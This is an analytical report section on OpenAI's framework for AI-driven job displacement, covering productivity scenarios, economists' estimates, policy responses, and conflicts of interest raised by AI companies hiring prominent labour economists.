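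OpenAI assumes a 10% productivity gain across all exposed tasks, while the gains in the table apply only where people use AI. Spread over all the tasks AI could do, the table's gains come to roughly 5%, 17% and 49%, so OpenAI's assumption falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two models define productivity and exposed tasks differently.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so stable employment data next year would fit any of them. Planners could decide in advance what would trigger more spending, such as two consecutive quarters in which hiring in high-risk jobs falls well below the level in similar regions.

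The model leaves out several things a regional planner would care about, including regional differences and rapid advances in robotics, which could reduce the number of physical jobs available to displaced office workers. It also assumes that a displaced worker who moves to another kind of occupation immediately earns the normal wage there. But Korinek and colleagues did account for how rarely people make such moves. Unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. Professionals may have more savings, but they seem less likely to move into the jobs that the model expects to grow.

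Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning MIT economist who is sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Ten percent of the framework's US total would be about 15 million jobs, near the top of McKinsey's range, although the two estimates may define displacement differently.

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that uneven effects call for targeted, adaptive policy rather than sweeping intervention. OpenAI's separate advice for each group fits this approach. It also suits the modest scenario, and probably the substantial one, in which some workers face much more pressure than others. The extreme scenario would require far more than retraining programs for a few occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at the level expected without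 AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement Korinek helped organize. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, and that the signatories did not claim to have answers. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's Chatterji had said that jobs data contradicted fears of AI unemployment. Both positions can be right, because past data can be reassuring while the future remains very uncertain. But a planner who heard only about the reassuring data could easily prepare too little.

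### Whose interests the research serves

AI companies now employ some of the best-known economists who study AI and work. Tiku reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent professors, including Korinek and Jones, between May and July 2026. Acemoglu discussed this recruitment in *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (MIT Technology Review, 2026).

Critics worry that these economists will be unable to publish some of their work. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that academics who had joined tech companies sent him policy papers their employers would not let them release. He did not name the companies, and he is not a neutral observer because he chairs a political group that Anthropic backs. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks that researchers who only hope for a job at an AI company also avoid topics or recommendations it might dislike.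 Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, expects the new recruits to push for more public data but thinks the public will lose out if they cannot speak freely.

It is hard to guess which way OpenAI's framework might be biased. The company benefits if customers believe AI can do a lot of work, and also if governments do not expect mass unemployment. High exposure scores and a fairly small high-risk group serve both interests. But the framework also counts tasks as fully exposed even when AI needs extra software to do them, which tends to enlarge the high-risk group and makes the results less reassuring.

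The policy advice fits OpenAI's interests more clearly. Encouraging adoption and teaching every worker to use AI would both help create customers. Richmond's proposals for the four groups mostly give work to governments. None would have AI developers pay for retraining, though she points to a separate OpenAI paper on industrial policy for more ideas. A proposal can be good for both OpenAI and workers, but officials should ask for evidence from outside the company before spending public money on it.

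OpenAI presents its research as a public service. According to Tiku, Chatterji wrote in July that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open". In OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"*, the economics team writes that it strongly believes AI is transformational and already does some valuable work as well as trained professionals. If so, waiting years for perfect data would be a mistake. But when research is published quickly, officials may act on its classifications before outsiders can check them.

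OpenAI has also set up an Economic Research Exchange, which supports outside researchers on projects with agreed milestones, data-handling rules and a review process. It could supply some of the missing scrutiny if researchers can choose questions that are awkward for the company and publish results it dislikes.
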